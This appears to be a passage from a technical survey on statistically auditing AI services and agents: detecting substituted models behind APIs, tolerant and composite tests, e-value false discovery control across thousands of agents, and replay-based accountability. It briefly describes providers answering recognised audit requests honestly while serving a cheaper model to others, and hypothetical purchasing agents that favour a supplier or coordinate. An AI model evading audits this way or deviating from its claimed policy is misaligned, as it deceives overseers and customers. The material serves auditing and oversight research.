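The hardest substitute to detect is a slightly altered copy of the claimed model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from two large Llama models with answers from versions stored at lower numerical precision. Their test compared the mixed answers with text from the original models. When 20% of the answers came from the lower-precision version, the test flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

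In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared one answer from the provider with 100 from their own copy of the model, for each of 100 prompts. They ranked the answers by how predictable their words were to the model. If the provider was honest, its answers should be equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

In one study, detection rates averaged over all levels of substitution, from none to full, were 39%, 59% and 64% for three models stored at 4-bit precision. For 8-bit versions of the same models, they were 5%, 5% and 13%, little or no better than the 5% false-alarm rate. According to the study's mathematical analysis, when the shift in a model's word probabilities is small, the number of requests needed to detect it grows as the inverse square of that shift.

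*API-TAIL* (2026) gives results for specific shares. It looks for individual answers that are very unlikely to come from the claimed model. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on any of 26 honest services. The table shows how often it detected a substitution in 200 short answers, and the last column shows the effect of doubling that number.

| Claimed model and substitute | 5% share | 10% share | 25% share | 10% share, 400 answers |
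| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous release | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by a smaller Qwen model | 29% | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by a DeepSeek model | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a cheaper Gemma model | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Detection depends as much on the substitute as on its share. Longer answers usually helped, raising the detection rate for a 10% share of the previous Qwen release from 33% to 69%. But when the same release came from its developer's own platform, the test never detected a 10% share in the longer answers and detected a 25% share only 7% of the time.

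*KBF* (2026) reports the smallest share that the audit catches 95% of the time. For four pairs of models of similar quality, this share ranged from 34% to 75% after one round of questions and from 22% to 55% after two.

Some substitutions are easier to detect than the inverse-square rule suggests. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask a service for random numbers or strings, because different models favour different answers to such requests. If the substitute often gives answers that the claimed model almost never gives, a few of those answers are enough to detect it. The number of requests needed then grows roughly as the inverse of the substituted share, so halving the share only doubles the number. Where preliminary tests had shown a clear enough difference between the models, they detected a 30% share 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

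In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study services that pass requests to other companies' models. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the pattern of answers with a stored reference. These 250 requests cost less than five cents and were usually enough to detect a complete substitution of the model.

For partial substitution, they estimated the share of answers that came from the substitute instead of reporting detection rates. In simulations where that share was half, the typical error was 6.1 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3.0 points with 200. Quadrupling the data roughly halved the error, as expected, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

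These results all assume that the provider treats audit requests like any others. A provider that recognises them can answer them with the model it claims to use and serve everyone else a cheaper one. The divergence on the audited requests is then zero, so no number of audit requests will reveal the substitution. Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by sending prompts from real users' conversations, which are harder to distinguish from normal traffic.

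## What if the claimed policy is known only approximately?

The calculations so far treat the claimed probabilities as exact. But an honest agent may buy from C in 1.3% of tied rounds while its operator claims 1% in good faith. A bribe that raised C's share by the same amount would look the same in the log, so statistics alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Where the errors come from

The operator may not have disclosed every setting. As *API-TAIL* points out, honest companies that serve language models choose their own temperature and rules for excluding unlikely tokens. Many also add a default system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text) or a repetition penalty. Each of these choices changes the model's probabilities, but companies usually don't document them.

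The log may also omit something the agent saw. The claimed policy raises C's probability from 1% to 10% when A is short of stock. If shortages affect one tied round in 30 and the log doesn't record them, C's overall share will be 1.3% even though the agent has followed its policy.

Numerical differences, such as the batching effect that Hydari and Iqbal describe, are another source of error. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Fixing the random seed does not remove this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures how much the probability of a model's top token varies across 12 runtime configurations, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also studies probabilities instead of the finished text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares five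 programs for running models while holding the rest of the environment fixed, and API-TAIL cites it as evidence that the choice of program can change a model's output.

Finally, the operator may know the policy only from samples. An agent that buys from C 1.3% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of doing so ten times or fewer in 1,000 test rounds. Its operator could then easily claim 1%.

### More data makes the problem worse

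Suppose the agent's actual probabilities are 0.897 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.013 for C. Their KL divergence from the claimed policy is

0.897 × ln(0.897/0.90) + 0.013 × ln(0.013/0.01) ≈ 0.0004 nats per round

A test that is open to any alternative will eventually detect this difference. With a false-accusation rate of 0.001, it needs 6.9 nats of evidence. That takes about 17,000 rounds on average if the test starts with the right alternative, and perhaps 10,000 more if it has to estimate C's share. After 17,000 rounds, C would typically have 221 orders, about four standard deviations above the expected 170. After 100,000 rounds, the log would typically be about 10¹⁸ times as probable under a 1.3% share as under a 1% share.

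The accusation is correct only if the operator meant exactly 1%, and few operators who say 1% do. If we read the claim as an approximation, the accusation is false even though the actual policy differs from the claimed one, and a longer log makes this false accusation more likely.

Testing only for a specific suspicion, such as a 5% share for C, helps because this agent's purchases then lower the log of the running ratio by about 0.02 nats per round on average. The guarantee still weakens, since the agent's chance of ever being accused could be as high as 0.6% instead of 0.1%. If an honest agent gave C more than about 2.5% of its orders, the ratio would rise on average and the firm would be certain to accuse it eventually.

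### Testing against a range of honest policies

One remedy is to replace the single claimed policy with a set of acceptable ones, which statisticians call a composite hypothesis. The firm might accept any share for C up to 1.5%, with the difference coming from A. An accusation then requires evidence against every policy in the set.

*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) gives a general way to do this. The numerator of the likelihood ratio is still the probability of the log under the suspected policy, and the denominator is the probability of the log under the acceptable policy that fits it best. The firm accuses the agent if the ratio exceeds 1/α.

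If the agent is honest, its actual policy is in the set, and the ratio against that policy has an expected value of at most 1. The best-fitting policy makes the log at least as probable as the actual policy does, so the ratio against the best-fitting policy is no larger. The firm therefore keeps its guarantee without knowing which acceptable policy the agent follows. A version that updates after every round stays valid however often the firm checks.

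The firm may choose the honest policy after seeing the whole log, because that choice can only help the agent. But it must fix the suspected policy in advance or learn it from separate data. In the basic method, it fits the suspected policy to one half of the data and calculates the ratio on the other half.

The 100-round log with seven purchases from C had a ratio of about 1,700 against the exact claim. If the acceptable range goes up to 1.5%, the ratio falls to about 160, which is too low for an accusation. The table shows how much longer detection takes when the firm tests for the correct share with α = 0.001. Its figures ignore the overshoot from the last purchase.

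| C's actual share | Average rounds, claim of exactly 1% | Average rounds, claim of up to 1.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 167 | 267 |
| 3% | 524 | 1,170 |
| 2% | 1,763 | 9,000 |
| 1.3% | 16,600 | Within the accepted range |

The extra delay is modest for a large deviation but grows quickly as C's share approaches the edge of the range.

Universal inference also loses efficiency. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) puts the loss at a factor of about two to four in standard problems where the usual likelihood ratio test works. Wasserman and colleagues tried universal inference on a harder problem, deciding whether 200 data points came from one bell curve or a mixture of two. They allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, but the actual rate was near zero. Another method, based on simulated data, detected more mixtures, though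 nobody has proved that it keeps its false-positive rate within the limit.

For a language model, finding the best-fitting honest policy could be impossible, because the search might have to cover every prompt the operator could have used. Wasserman and colleagues note that an upper limit on that policy's probability is enough. A loose limit keeps the guarantee but makes deviations harder to detect.

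### Limiting what one action can prove

In 1965, the statistician Peter Huber proposed a different remedy, clipping the likelihood ratio for each action. A ratio outside a set range counts as the nearest limit of that range. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the ordinary test can perform very badly when some data are contaminated, and that Huber's clipped test, with the right limits, has the best possible worst-case performance.

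Huber did not explain how to set the threshold for a chosen false-accusation rate. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, solve this by slightly shrinking each clipped ratio so that its expected value is at most 1 for every honest agent within the permitted error. They measure the error by total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move between actions to turn one policy into another. In our example, moving 0.3 percentage points from A to C turns the claimed policy into the honest deployment, so the distance is 0.003.

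If the firm allows for an error of that size, the formulas lower the ratio for a purchase from C from 5 to about 3.84 and raise the ratio for A from 0.956 to 0.959. The formulas then divide each ratio by about 1.0001. An agent that sends 5% of its orders to C lasts about 222 rounds on average instead of 167.

In return, the firm doesn't need to know what caused the error. The honest probabilities can change from round to round in response to earlier purchases, provided they never move more than 0.3 percentage points from the claim. A long shortage that the log doesn't record could still violate this condition, since C's probability would be much higher while it lasted.

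The permitted error must be less than half the distance between the claimed and suspected policies, which here means less than two percentage points. If the permitted error were two points, an agent that gave C 3% of its orders could be either honest or deviating.

Clipping is most useful when a claimed probability is tiny. In the earlier example, the claimed probability of a payment to an unapproved account was one in a billion, and the likelihood ratio was 10 million. If the firm allows an error of just one in 100,000, clipping cuts the ratio to about 1,000.

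### Accusing only beyond a stated distance

Clipping requires a suspected policy. A firm without one can use a tolerant test, which accuses an agent only if its policy is more than a stated distance from the claimed one. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) argue that such tests are needed because it is unrealistic to assume that anyone knows a distribution precisely. They calculate how many additional samples the tolerance requires.

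Suppose a test must detect a difference of some fixed size from a claimed distribution over n possible outcomes. If an honest agent matches the claim exactly, the number of samples needed grows as √n. If an honest agent may differ from the claim by up to half that size, the number grows as n/log n. For a million outcomes, √n is 1,000 and n/log n is about 72,000, using the natural logarithm. These are growth rates, not actual sample sizes, but they show why allowing for an approximate claim requires few extra samples for an agent choosing among three suppliers and many for one writing free text.

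Between these extremes, the number of extra samples needed for tolerance depends on the tolerated distance divided by the square of the distance to be detected. A small enough tolerance adds almost none. But halving both distances doubles this ratio, so a firm that wants to detect smaller deviations needs more extra samples even if it reduces its tolerance in proportion.

For language models, the problem becomes easier if the auditor reduces each answer to a single score. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) imagine a regulator that has certified a model and later sends it prompts to check that its behaviour hasn't changed. The certified version and the current one answer the same prompts, and a program scores the answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how to bet on the difference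 between the scores.

To build in the tolerance, the test divides each bet's payoff by e^ε, where ε is the permitted distance. This subtracts ε nats of evidence per prompt. If a difference yields less than ε nats per prompt on average, the bettor loses money on average, and the difference does not build up into evidence for an accusation.

Richter and colleagues chose the tolerance, ε, by measuring harmless variation. The distance between a Llama 3 model and the same model with different sampling settings was 0.0038. With that tolerance and 4,000 samples per test, in all 24 repetitions they detected all five versions retrained on unrelated tasks. Detection rates fell as they raised ε towards each version's actual distance from the original. In a translation experiment, they set ε at 0.0072, the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test still detected a much better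 translation model in nearly all cases after 100 samples.

The test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, such as a hidden response to a particular trigger phrase. It also needs a good way to score the behaviour, and nobody has one yet for some of the most worrying kinds, such as deception.

### Comparing samples when the probabilities are unknown

Sometimes the auditor has only outputs and no probabilities. A two-sample test can then compare outputs from the suspected service with outputs from a trusted reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for companies that served Meta's Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that define the model) anyone can download and run.

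The test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which the two texts match. If the company serves the reference model, an answer from the company and one from the reference should match at about as many positions as two answers from the same source. To see how large a gap chance could produce, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the source labels on the answers and recalculate the gap.

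In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models, with an average of ten answers per prompt. The altered models included versions stored at lower precision and versions that added a watermark, a pattern in word choice that makes the text recognisable later.

Gao and colleagues audited 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. They accepted two versions of each model as honest, one at full precision and one at 16-bit precision, and rejected a service only if its answers differed significantly from both. An honest company serves at least one of these versions, and its answers will rarely differ significantly from that version's, so the false-alarm rate stays within its limit. Requiring both differences also makes some real changes harder to detect.

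The audit flagged 11 of the 31 services. Some were further from the reference than a completely different model would have been. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the outputs. This is good evidence that undisclosed changes were common at the time, but it doesn't show that any company was cheating, since a badly implemented sampling setting could also cause a flag.

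Passing the test does not prove honesty either, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns of this limit when it uses the method to check "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known commercial models.

Two-sample tests need more data than tests against a known distribution because both samples contain random variation. Canonne and colleagues show that, for a difference of fixed size, the number of samples needed grows as n^(2/3) rather than √n, where n is the number of possible outcomes. For a million outcomes, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and √n is 1,000. A reference sample also doesn't solve the original problem, because a test for exact equality will eventually flag even a harmless difference between the reference and the live service.

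### What belongs in the honest set?

API-TAIL accepts a much wider range of honest behaviour than Gao and colleagues did. For each of its four combinations of model and request type, it used its own runs of the claimed model under 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, precisions and default prompts.

The audit measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, then finds the single temperature at which the answers, taken together, are about as improbable as expected. This removes much of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. If a company sometimes uses a cheaper model, some individual answers remain improbable at any temperature. The audit counts these answers and flags the service if the count exceeds a limit. That limit comes from the honest configuration that produces the most such answers, and was between five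 and eight out of 200.

Without the temperature adjustment, the limit had to be so high that the audit caught none of the 10% substitutions in three of the four settings. *API-TAIL* also adapted Gao and colleagues' test and Zhu and colleagues' ranking test to the same range of honest configurations, and neither caught a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

The audit is designed to flag each configuration in the set at most 5% of the time. Its worst rate on an ordinary honest service was slightly higher, at 6.9%, presumably because the set didn't match that service's settings exactly.

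The result depends heavily on what the set includes. One model's developer applied a penalty for repetition on its own platform. When the researchers removed all five penalty configurations from the set, the audit flagged the developer's own service 26.9% of the time on short answers. With the penalties included, the highest rate for any ordinary service in that setting was 3.5%. Another service documented that it added its own system prompt, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. The set included a default system prompt, but evidently not one with the same effect.

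### Learning the likelihood ratio from past runs

When nobody can write down either policy, the auditor can try to learn the likelihood ratio directly from examples. *E-valuator*, the alarm for failing agent runs, does this with past runs whose outcomes are known. A simple statistical model estimates the odds of failure from the verifier's scores so far. By Bayes' rule, dividing those odds by the overall odds of failure in the past runs gives an estimate of the ratio.

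If the ratio were exact, 1/α would be a safe threshold. Because the ratio is only an estimate, the software sets the threshold using a separate group of successful runs. It records the highest ratio each run reached and picks a threshold that few of them exceeded, with a margin because the number of runs is limited.

On a set of question-answering tasks with a false-alarm limit of 40%, a method that treated the estimated ratio as exact raised false alarms in 41% of successful runs. E-valuator, which allows for error in the estimate, raised them in 31%. It caught 78% of the failing runs, compared with 84% for the other method. Across six sets of tasks, E-valuator stayed within every false-alarm limit tested.

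A purchasing firm could do the same with logs from honest and deviating agents, but to be 95% confident of a false-accusation rate of at most 0.001, it would need nearly 3,000 complete honest logs just to set the threshold. The guarantee would cover only logs of the same kind, and someone would first have to establish that the agents that produced them were honest. If some had already been favouring C, the firm would treat that favouritism as normal.

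### Who should bear the burden of a vague claim?

Every remedy that protects honest agents from small errors also lets dishonest ones deviate somewhat. An operator that claims "up to 1.5%" can send C 50 extra orders in every 10,000 indefinitely, and claiming "up to 5%" makes the suspected policy compliant. Operators would have a good reason to make vague claims if vagueness always counted in their favour.

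The operator can also usually describe the policy more precisely than anyone else. It knows the prompts and settings, and it can run the agent thousands of times before making a claim, whereas an outsider may have only the log. This is a good reason to make the operator state an acceptable range in advance and hold it to that range.

Accusers should not hold operators to the exact probabilities they publish. Otherwise, an operator that published "1%" could face an accusation over rounding, while one that said only "mostly from A" would be safe. Some variation also comes from things the operator doesn't control, such as how a model supplier batches requests.

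A fair division of responsibility would depend on who could have prevented the error. If the operator disclosed a setting, the auditor should include it among the honest possibilities. The service documented its system prompt, so a flag caused by that prompt would be the auditor's mistake. An operator that kept a relevant setting secret should have to reveal it or provide reference runs when a test raises doubts, and it shouldn't be able to widen its claim afterwards to fit the log. Customers can also consider the width of the range when choosing an agent. For example, a firm that cares about favouritism could refuse an agent whose operator won't promise to keep C below 2%.

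The wording of the accusation should match the hypothesis that the test rejected. Strong evidence against a rate of exactly 1% justifies asking the operator to correct its documentation. Only evidence against the whole accepted range supports a finding that the agent deviated from what its operator promised.

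## How should the threshold change when thousands of agents are monitored?

Suppose a company runs 10,000 purchasing agents and ten of them favour C. Its test flags 0.1% of honest agents and 95% of deviating ones. If the company accuses every agent flagged, it will accuse about ten of the 9,990 honest agents and nine or ten of the deviating ones, so about half of its accusations will be false.

The share of accusations that are false depends on how many agents deviate. If 100 did, about 9% would be false, and if none did, all would be. A threshold that looks strict for one agent can therefore be much too low for a large group.

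### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false accusation in the whole group. In the example, it is above 99.99% if the agents' draws are independent, even though each honest agent has only a 0.1% chance of being accused. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accusations that are false, counted as zero when nobody is accused. In the example, it is about 50%.

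In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate. One reason to do so, according to *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, is that people will often tolerate more false rejections when there are more rejections in total. Two false accusations would discredit an auditor who made only three, but might not discredit one who made 200.

If every agent is honest, the false discovery rate equals the chance of making at least one false accusation, because any accusation makes the false share 100%. Otherwise the false discovery rate is never higher than that chance, so applying the same limit to it usually allows more accusations.

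### Correcting for ten agents

The table shows ten agents, ranked by how often they bought from C in 100 tied rounds. Each also bought from B nine times. The p-value is the chance that an honest agent would buy from C at least that often.

| Agent | Purchases from C | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Likelihood ratio | e-BH limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 0.00007 | 0.005 | 1,700 | 200 |
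| 2 | 6 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 330 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0034 | 0.015 | 63 | 67 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0034 | 0.020 | 63 | 50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 12 | 40 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.079 | 0.030 | 2.3 | 33 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 0.4 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.040 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.045 | 0.08 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 20 |

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing the allowed rate equally among the agents. To keep the rate at or below 5% for ten agents, the company accuses an agent only if its p-value is at most 0.05/10, or 0.005. The chance of at least one false accusation can't exceed the sum of each agent's chance of being falsely accused, so the limit holds however the agents' logs are related. In the table, the company would accuse agents 1 to 4.

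The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. At 5%, it works as follows:

1. Rank the agents from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Give the agent in place k a limit of 0.05 × k/10.
3. Find the last agent in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Accuse that agent and every agent ranked above it.

The last agent within its limit is agent 5, so the company accuses agents 1 to 5. To see why the limits increase, suppose the company accuses everyone with a p-value of at most 0.025. Even if all ten agents were honest, it would expect to make at most 0.25 false accusations, which is 5% of the five it makes here.

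For 10,000 agents, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for the running likelihood ratio to 10,000/0.05, or 200,000. This is 200 times the single-agent threshold of 1,000, but the average detection time rises only from about 167 tied rounds to 295. Every further tenfold increase in the number of agents adds about 56 rounds. The added delay is modest if a company can wait, but a company with short logs will miss many more deviations.

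### Copies of the same model

Many of the 10,000 agents may be copies of one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the concern, formalised by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, that institutions using the same model will all make the same errors. Separately trained models often give similar answers too, although *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether they agree "too much" depends on how often one assumes independent models would agree. Deviations can also cluster because cheating can spread between agents, as it did in Vaid's networks. If C can fill only a few orders a day, one agent's purchase also makes another's less likely.

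The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. For other kinds of dependence, the guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate must be multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K for K agents, as *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) explains. With 10,000 agents this factor is about 9.8, so a 5% limit could become 49%.

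Their alternative, e-BH, uses e-values, such as the running likelihood ratio. It ranks the agents from the largest e-value to the smallest and compares the e-value in place k with a limit of K/(kα), where α is the permitted false discovery rate. It then accuses every agent down to the last one that reaches its limit. In the table, agent 3 falls short, with 63 against 67, but agent 4 passes, with 63 against 50, so the company accuses agents 1 to 4. With a Bonferroni threshold of 200 for the likelihood ratios, it would accuse only agents 1 and 2.

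The proof is short. If e-BH accuses R agents, each of them has an e-value of at least K/(αR). An honest agent on the list makes up 1/R of the accusations, which is at most α/K times its e-value. Adding these up gives

false share of accusations ≤ (α/K) × sum of the honest agents' e-values

There are at most K honest agents, and each has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share of accusations that are false is at most α. This holds even if the logs are related, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

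But this guarantee is about an average, and dependence can make individual results much worse. In the extreme case, 10,000 honest copies share all their random draws and so produce identical logs. The e-BH limit for accusing all of them is 20, so the company has up to a 5% chance of accusing them all at once, which is consistent with a false discovery rate of 5%. With Bonferroni, the chance would be at most one in 200,000.

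The guarantee also doesn't cover an error in the claimed policy that all the copies share. Suppose each honest copy buys from C 1.3% of the time when the operator claims 1%. Its expected likelihood ratio grows by 1.2% per round and reaches about 3.3 after 100 rounds. Wang and Ramdas show that the 5% limit rises by the same factor, to 17%. After 1,000 rounds the limit is far above 100% and therefore useless. The company needs to test against a range of acceptable policies before it combines the agents' results.

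### One stopping time for everyone

Gauthier and colleagues compared e-BH with family-wise control in simulated games. They tested whether a player would have earned more by switching to a particular action, rather than comparing two stated policies. With two players and two actions each, there were four hypotheses, and two of the switches were profitable. At a 20% error limit, family-wise control raised the alarm only when a running total reached 20, while e-BH also raised it when two totals reached 10. Over 300 runs, e-BH never raised the alarm later than family-wise control and was on average 1.15 times as fast.

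The difference was larger in a game of rock-paper-scissors with 20 players and 60 hypotheses, where the average time to the first alarm fell from 2,025 rounds to 1,248. Five players favoured Rock, while the other 15 chose evenly among the three actions, as they should have. Most alarms were about those 15, because they could have profited by switching to Paper against so much Rock. Gauthier and colleagues consider this correct, since the test detects that a group is out of equilibrium, not which players caused it. An auditor who treated the alarms as a list of culprits would therefore accuse mostly compliant players.

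The experiments also depend on which value of each running total e-BH uses. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Gauthier and colleagues mistakenly used the highest value each total had reached so far. After reviewers pointed out the mistake, they revised the procedure to use the current values of all the totals and stop them together when e-BH first makes an accusation.

By Ville's inequality, a past peak is enough to accuse a single agent. But the proof for e-BH requires the value used for each honest agent to have an expectation of at most 1, and the expectation of a peak can be much higher. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives a counterexample with two honest agents whose totals never rise in the same round. Their totals can peak at different times, and using the peaks raises the false discovery rate to about 1.08 times its limit,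 so the e-BH guarantee does not hold for peaks in general. Using the peaks is safe if the agents are independent.

With two agents and a 5% limit, e-BH accuses one agent if its total is at least 40, or both if each total is at least 20. Suppose agent 1 has a total of 30 and agent 2 has 15, and a day later the totals are 15 and 30. The company can't accuse either agent, although it could have accused both if it had decided the day before to stop testing agent 1. It may stop testing different agents at different times, but it can't choose those times in hindsight. Tavyrikov and colleagues propose shrinking each agent's peak total enough to make it a valid e-value. One of their formulas takes the square root and subtracts 1, which turns a peak of 1,000 into about 31, so the company loses a lot of its ability to detect deviations.

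Even a common stopping time can make the evidence invalid if one agent's log reveals what another agent will do. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that evidence that is valid when the auditor looks only at one agent's log can become invalid when the auditor uses all the logs to decide when to stop. Suppose two copies use the same sequence of random numbers, with agent 2 one day behind agent 1. The auditor can see in agent 1's log that agent 2 is about to buy from A many times, and can stop just before those purchases lower agent 2's total. To rule this out, each agent's claimed probabilities must remain correct given all the logs so far. Agents that exchange messages about their next orders could easily violate this condition.

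### Agents that arrive later

Companies keep deploying new agents, so there may be no fixed K. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, propose a rule called e-LOND for hypotheses that arrive one at a time. Before testing begins, the company divides its error budget among all future agents with weights γ₁, γ₂ and so on, which add up to at most 1. It accuses agent t if its e-value reaches

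1 / [α × γₜ × (number of earlier accusations + 1)]

This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α for any dependence between the agents. Each accusation lowers the threshold for later ones, because a longer list can contain more false accusations without exceeding the permitted share.

The weights have to shrink eventually, so the order of arrival matters. With γₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)] and a 5% limit, the threshold is 40 for the first agent. For the hundredth, it is 202,000 if there have been no accusations, or 20,200 if there have been nine. For the thousandth, it is about 20 million with no earlier accusations. If the first and thousandth agents both send 5% of their tied orders to C, detection takes about 89 rounds for the first and 406 for the thousandth, a difference that their conduct doesn't justify. A company that can cap the number of agents could avoid much of this difference by giving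 them equal weights.

Under e-LOND, the company must also decide whether to accuse each agent before it sees the next. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) relaxes this rule to detect more, so later results can turn an earlier decision not to accuse into an accusation. That may suit a scientist looking for promising genes, but an agent's operator could reasonably object if the company accused the agent months later because of what other agents had done, with no new entries in the agent's own log.

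### Many behaviours per agent

The company may also test each agent for 50 kinds of deviation, such as favouring B or paying early. With 10,000 agents, that makes 500,000 hypotheses, and the Bonferroni threshold for each rises to 10 million.

Limiting the false discovery rate across all 500,000 hypotheses can be misleading, because most of the accused agents may still be honest. Suppose 95 of 100 findings are correct and concern two thoroughly corrupt agents, while the other five are false and concern five honest agents. Only 5% of the findings are false, but five of the seven accused agents are honest.

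It is better to calculate one e-value per agent. Wang and Ramdas suggest averaging the e-values within a group, which is valid however they depend on each other, and then applying e-BH to the averages. If only one of the 50 behaviours is suspicious, its likelihood ratio still has to reach 10 million when no other agent is accused. If several are suspicious, their ratios add up and the company can accuse the agent sooner. The company can then only claim that the agent deviates in some way, and it needs a further test to identify which behaviours deviate.

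Another option is to use early data to choose which hypotheses to test. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, Gauthier and colleagues used the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most suspicious of 60 hypotheses, then tested only those ten on later rounds. With e-BH, this reduced the average time to the first alarm from 1,248 rounds to 802, counting the first 50. The error limit still holds, but a real deviation that looks harmless in the first 50 rounds will go untested.

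### What does the list promise an accused agent?

With a false discovery rate of 5%, an auditor can expect an average of 5% of the accusations on a list to be false. The operator of agent 5 can't treat that figure as the probability that the accusation against that agent is false, because the average includes agent 1, against which the evidence is much stronger.

Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, repeated simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper. In some settings, the false discovery rate was at most 5%, but the last discovery on the list was false more than 30% of the time. In a simulation where the false discovery rate was limited to 20% and three quarters of the hypotheses were null, the last discovery was false more than half the time.

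Whether an agent is accused can also depend on unrelated misconduct. Suppose an agent in a group of 10,000 has a likelihood ratio of 2,000. On its own, it would be far below the e-BH limit of 200,000. But if another operator's 100 agents deviate blatantly and have enormous ratios, adding this agent brings the list to 101, the limit falls to 1,980, and the company accuses it. This makes sense if the 101 agents are comparable, because widespread deviation is a reason to suspect each of them more. But if only one in 1,000 agents from the accused agent's own operator deviates, the accused agent still has a 33% chance of being honest.

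Soloff and colleagues argue for judging each discovery by its local false discovery rate, which here is the probability that a particular accusation is false given the evidence. This is what the operator wants to know, but calculating it with Bayes' rule requires a base rate. For agent 5, whose likelihood ratio is 12, the probability that the accusation is false is about 8% if half of comparable agents deviate, 43% if one in ten does, and 99% if one in 1,000 does.

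Soloff and colleagues also offer a procedure that doesn't require the base rate. It subtracts 0.05 × k/10 from the p-value of the agent in place k and ends the list where the result is lowest. In the table, this happens at agent 4, so the company wouldn't accuse agent 5. For independent agents, the procedure limits the probability that the last accusation on the list is false. The proof assumes that p-values can take any value between 0 and 1, which these can't. In Soloff and colleagues' simulations, correlation between the tests pushed this probability above the limit. The limit also applies to whichever agent comes last, averaged over many lists, so it doesn't give a probability for a named agent.

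With thousands of agents, the company could try to estimate the base rate of deviation from the logs. If honest agents' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about half should be above 0.5, and few deviating agents' p-values will be. Doubling the number above 0.5 therefore gives a rough count of honest agents. But with 9,990 independent honest agents, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 100, so it can't distinguish ten deviating agents from none, or from 100. The method can show that deviation is common, but when deviation is rare, the company still has to investigate a random sample of agents. Even a sample of 1,000 would contain only one deviating agent on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

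## How must definitions of accountability change when agents act at random?

Every test described so far will sometimes accuse an honest agent. Computer scientists who work on accountable distributed systems, in which computers with different owners check one another, usually guarantee that this never happens. They can do so because they assume that an honest computer is deterministic. If an agent samples its actions, either the guarantee must be weakened or others must be able to check the sampling.

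### Replaying the log

In PeerReview, a system by Haeberlen and colleagues, each computer (node) keeps a signed log of its inputs and outputs. Other nodes act as its witnesses. From time to time they fetch the new entries, load a saved state into a reference copy of the node's software, feed it the logged inputs and compare its outputs with those in the log. Any difference is proof of a fault, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the replay.

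Suppose a node has ten units of storage to lend. It lends eight to one borrower and, before getting them back, five to another. Each borrower has seen only one harmless message, but the two signed messages together prove that the node broke its rules, so the witnesses expose it. If a node doesn't answer a request, the cause might be a slow network, so other nodes only suspect it, and they drop the suspicion when it answers.

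PeerReview must be accurate and complete. Accuracy means no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever. Completeness means that if a node's fault affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually expose, or permanently suspect, at least one of the faulty nodes involved. Nodes that never acknowledge a message also end up under permanent suspicion. In a test on a peer-to-peer email service, three nodes denied having a file they were storing, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer.

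Accuracy holds only if a correct node always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Making even ordinary programs do this takes some work. In one test, the Linux file system chose disk blocks partly at random, and Haeberlen and colleagues had to patch the operating system to remove the randomness.

### Replaying a sampling agent

Suppose a witness replays the purchasing agent's log, and the reference copy draws its own random numbers. In a tied round, an honest agent and the copy choose the same supplier with probability

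0.90² + 0.09² + 0.01² ≈ 0.818

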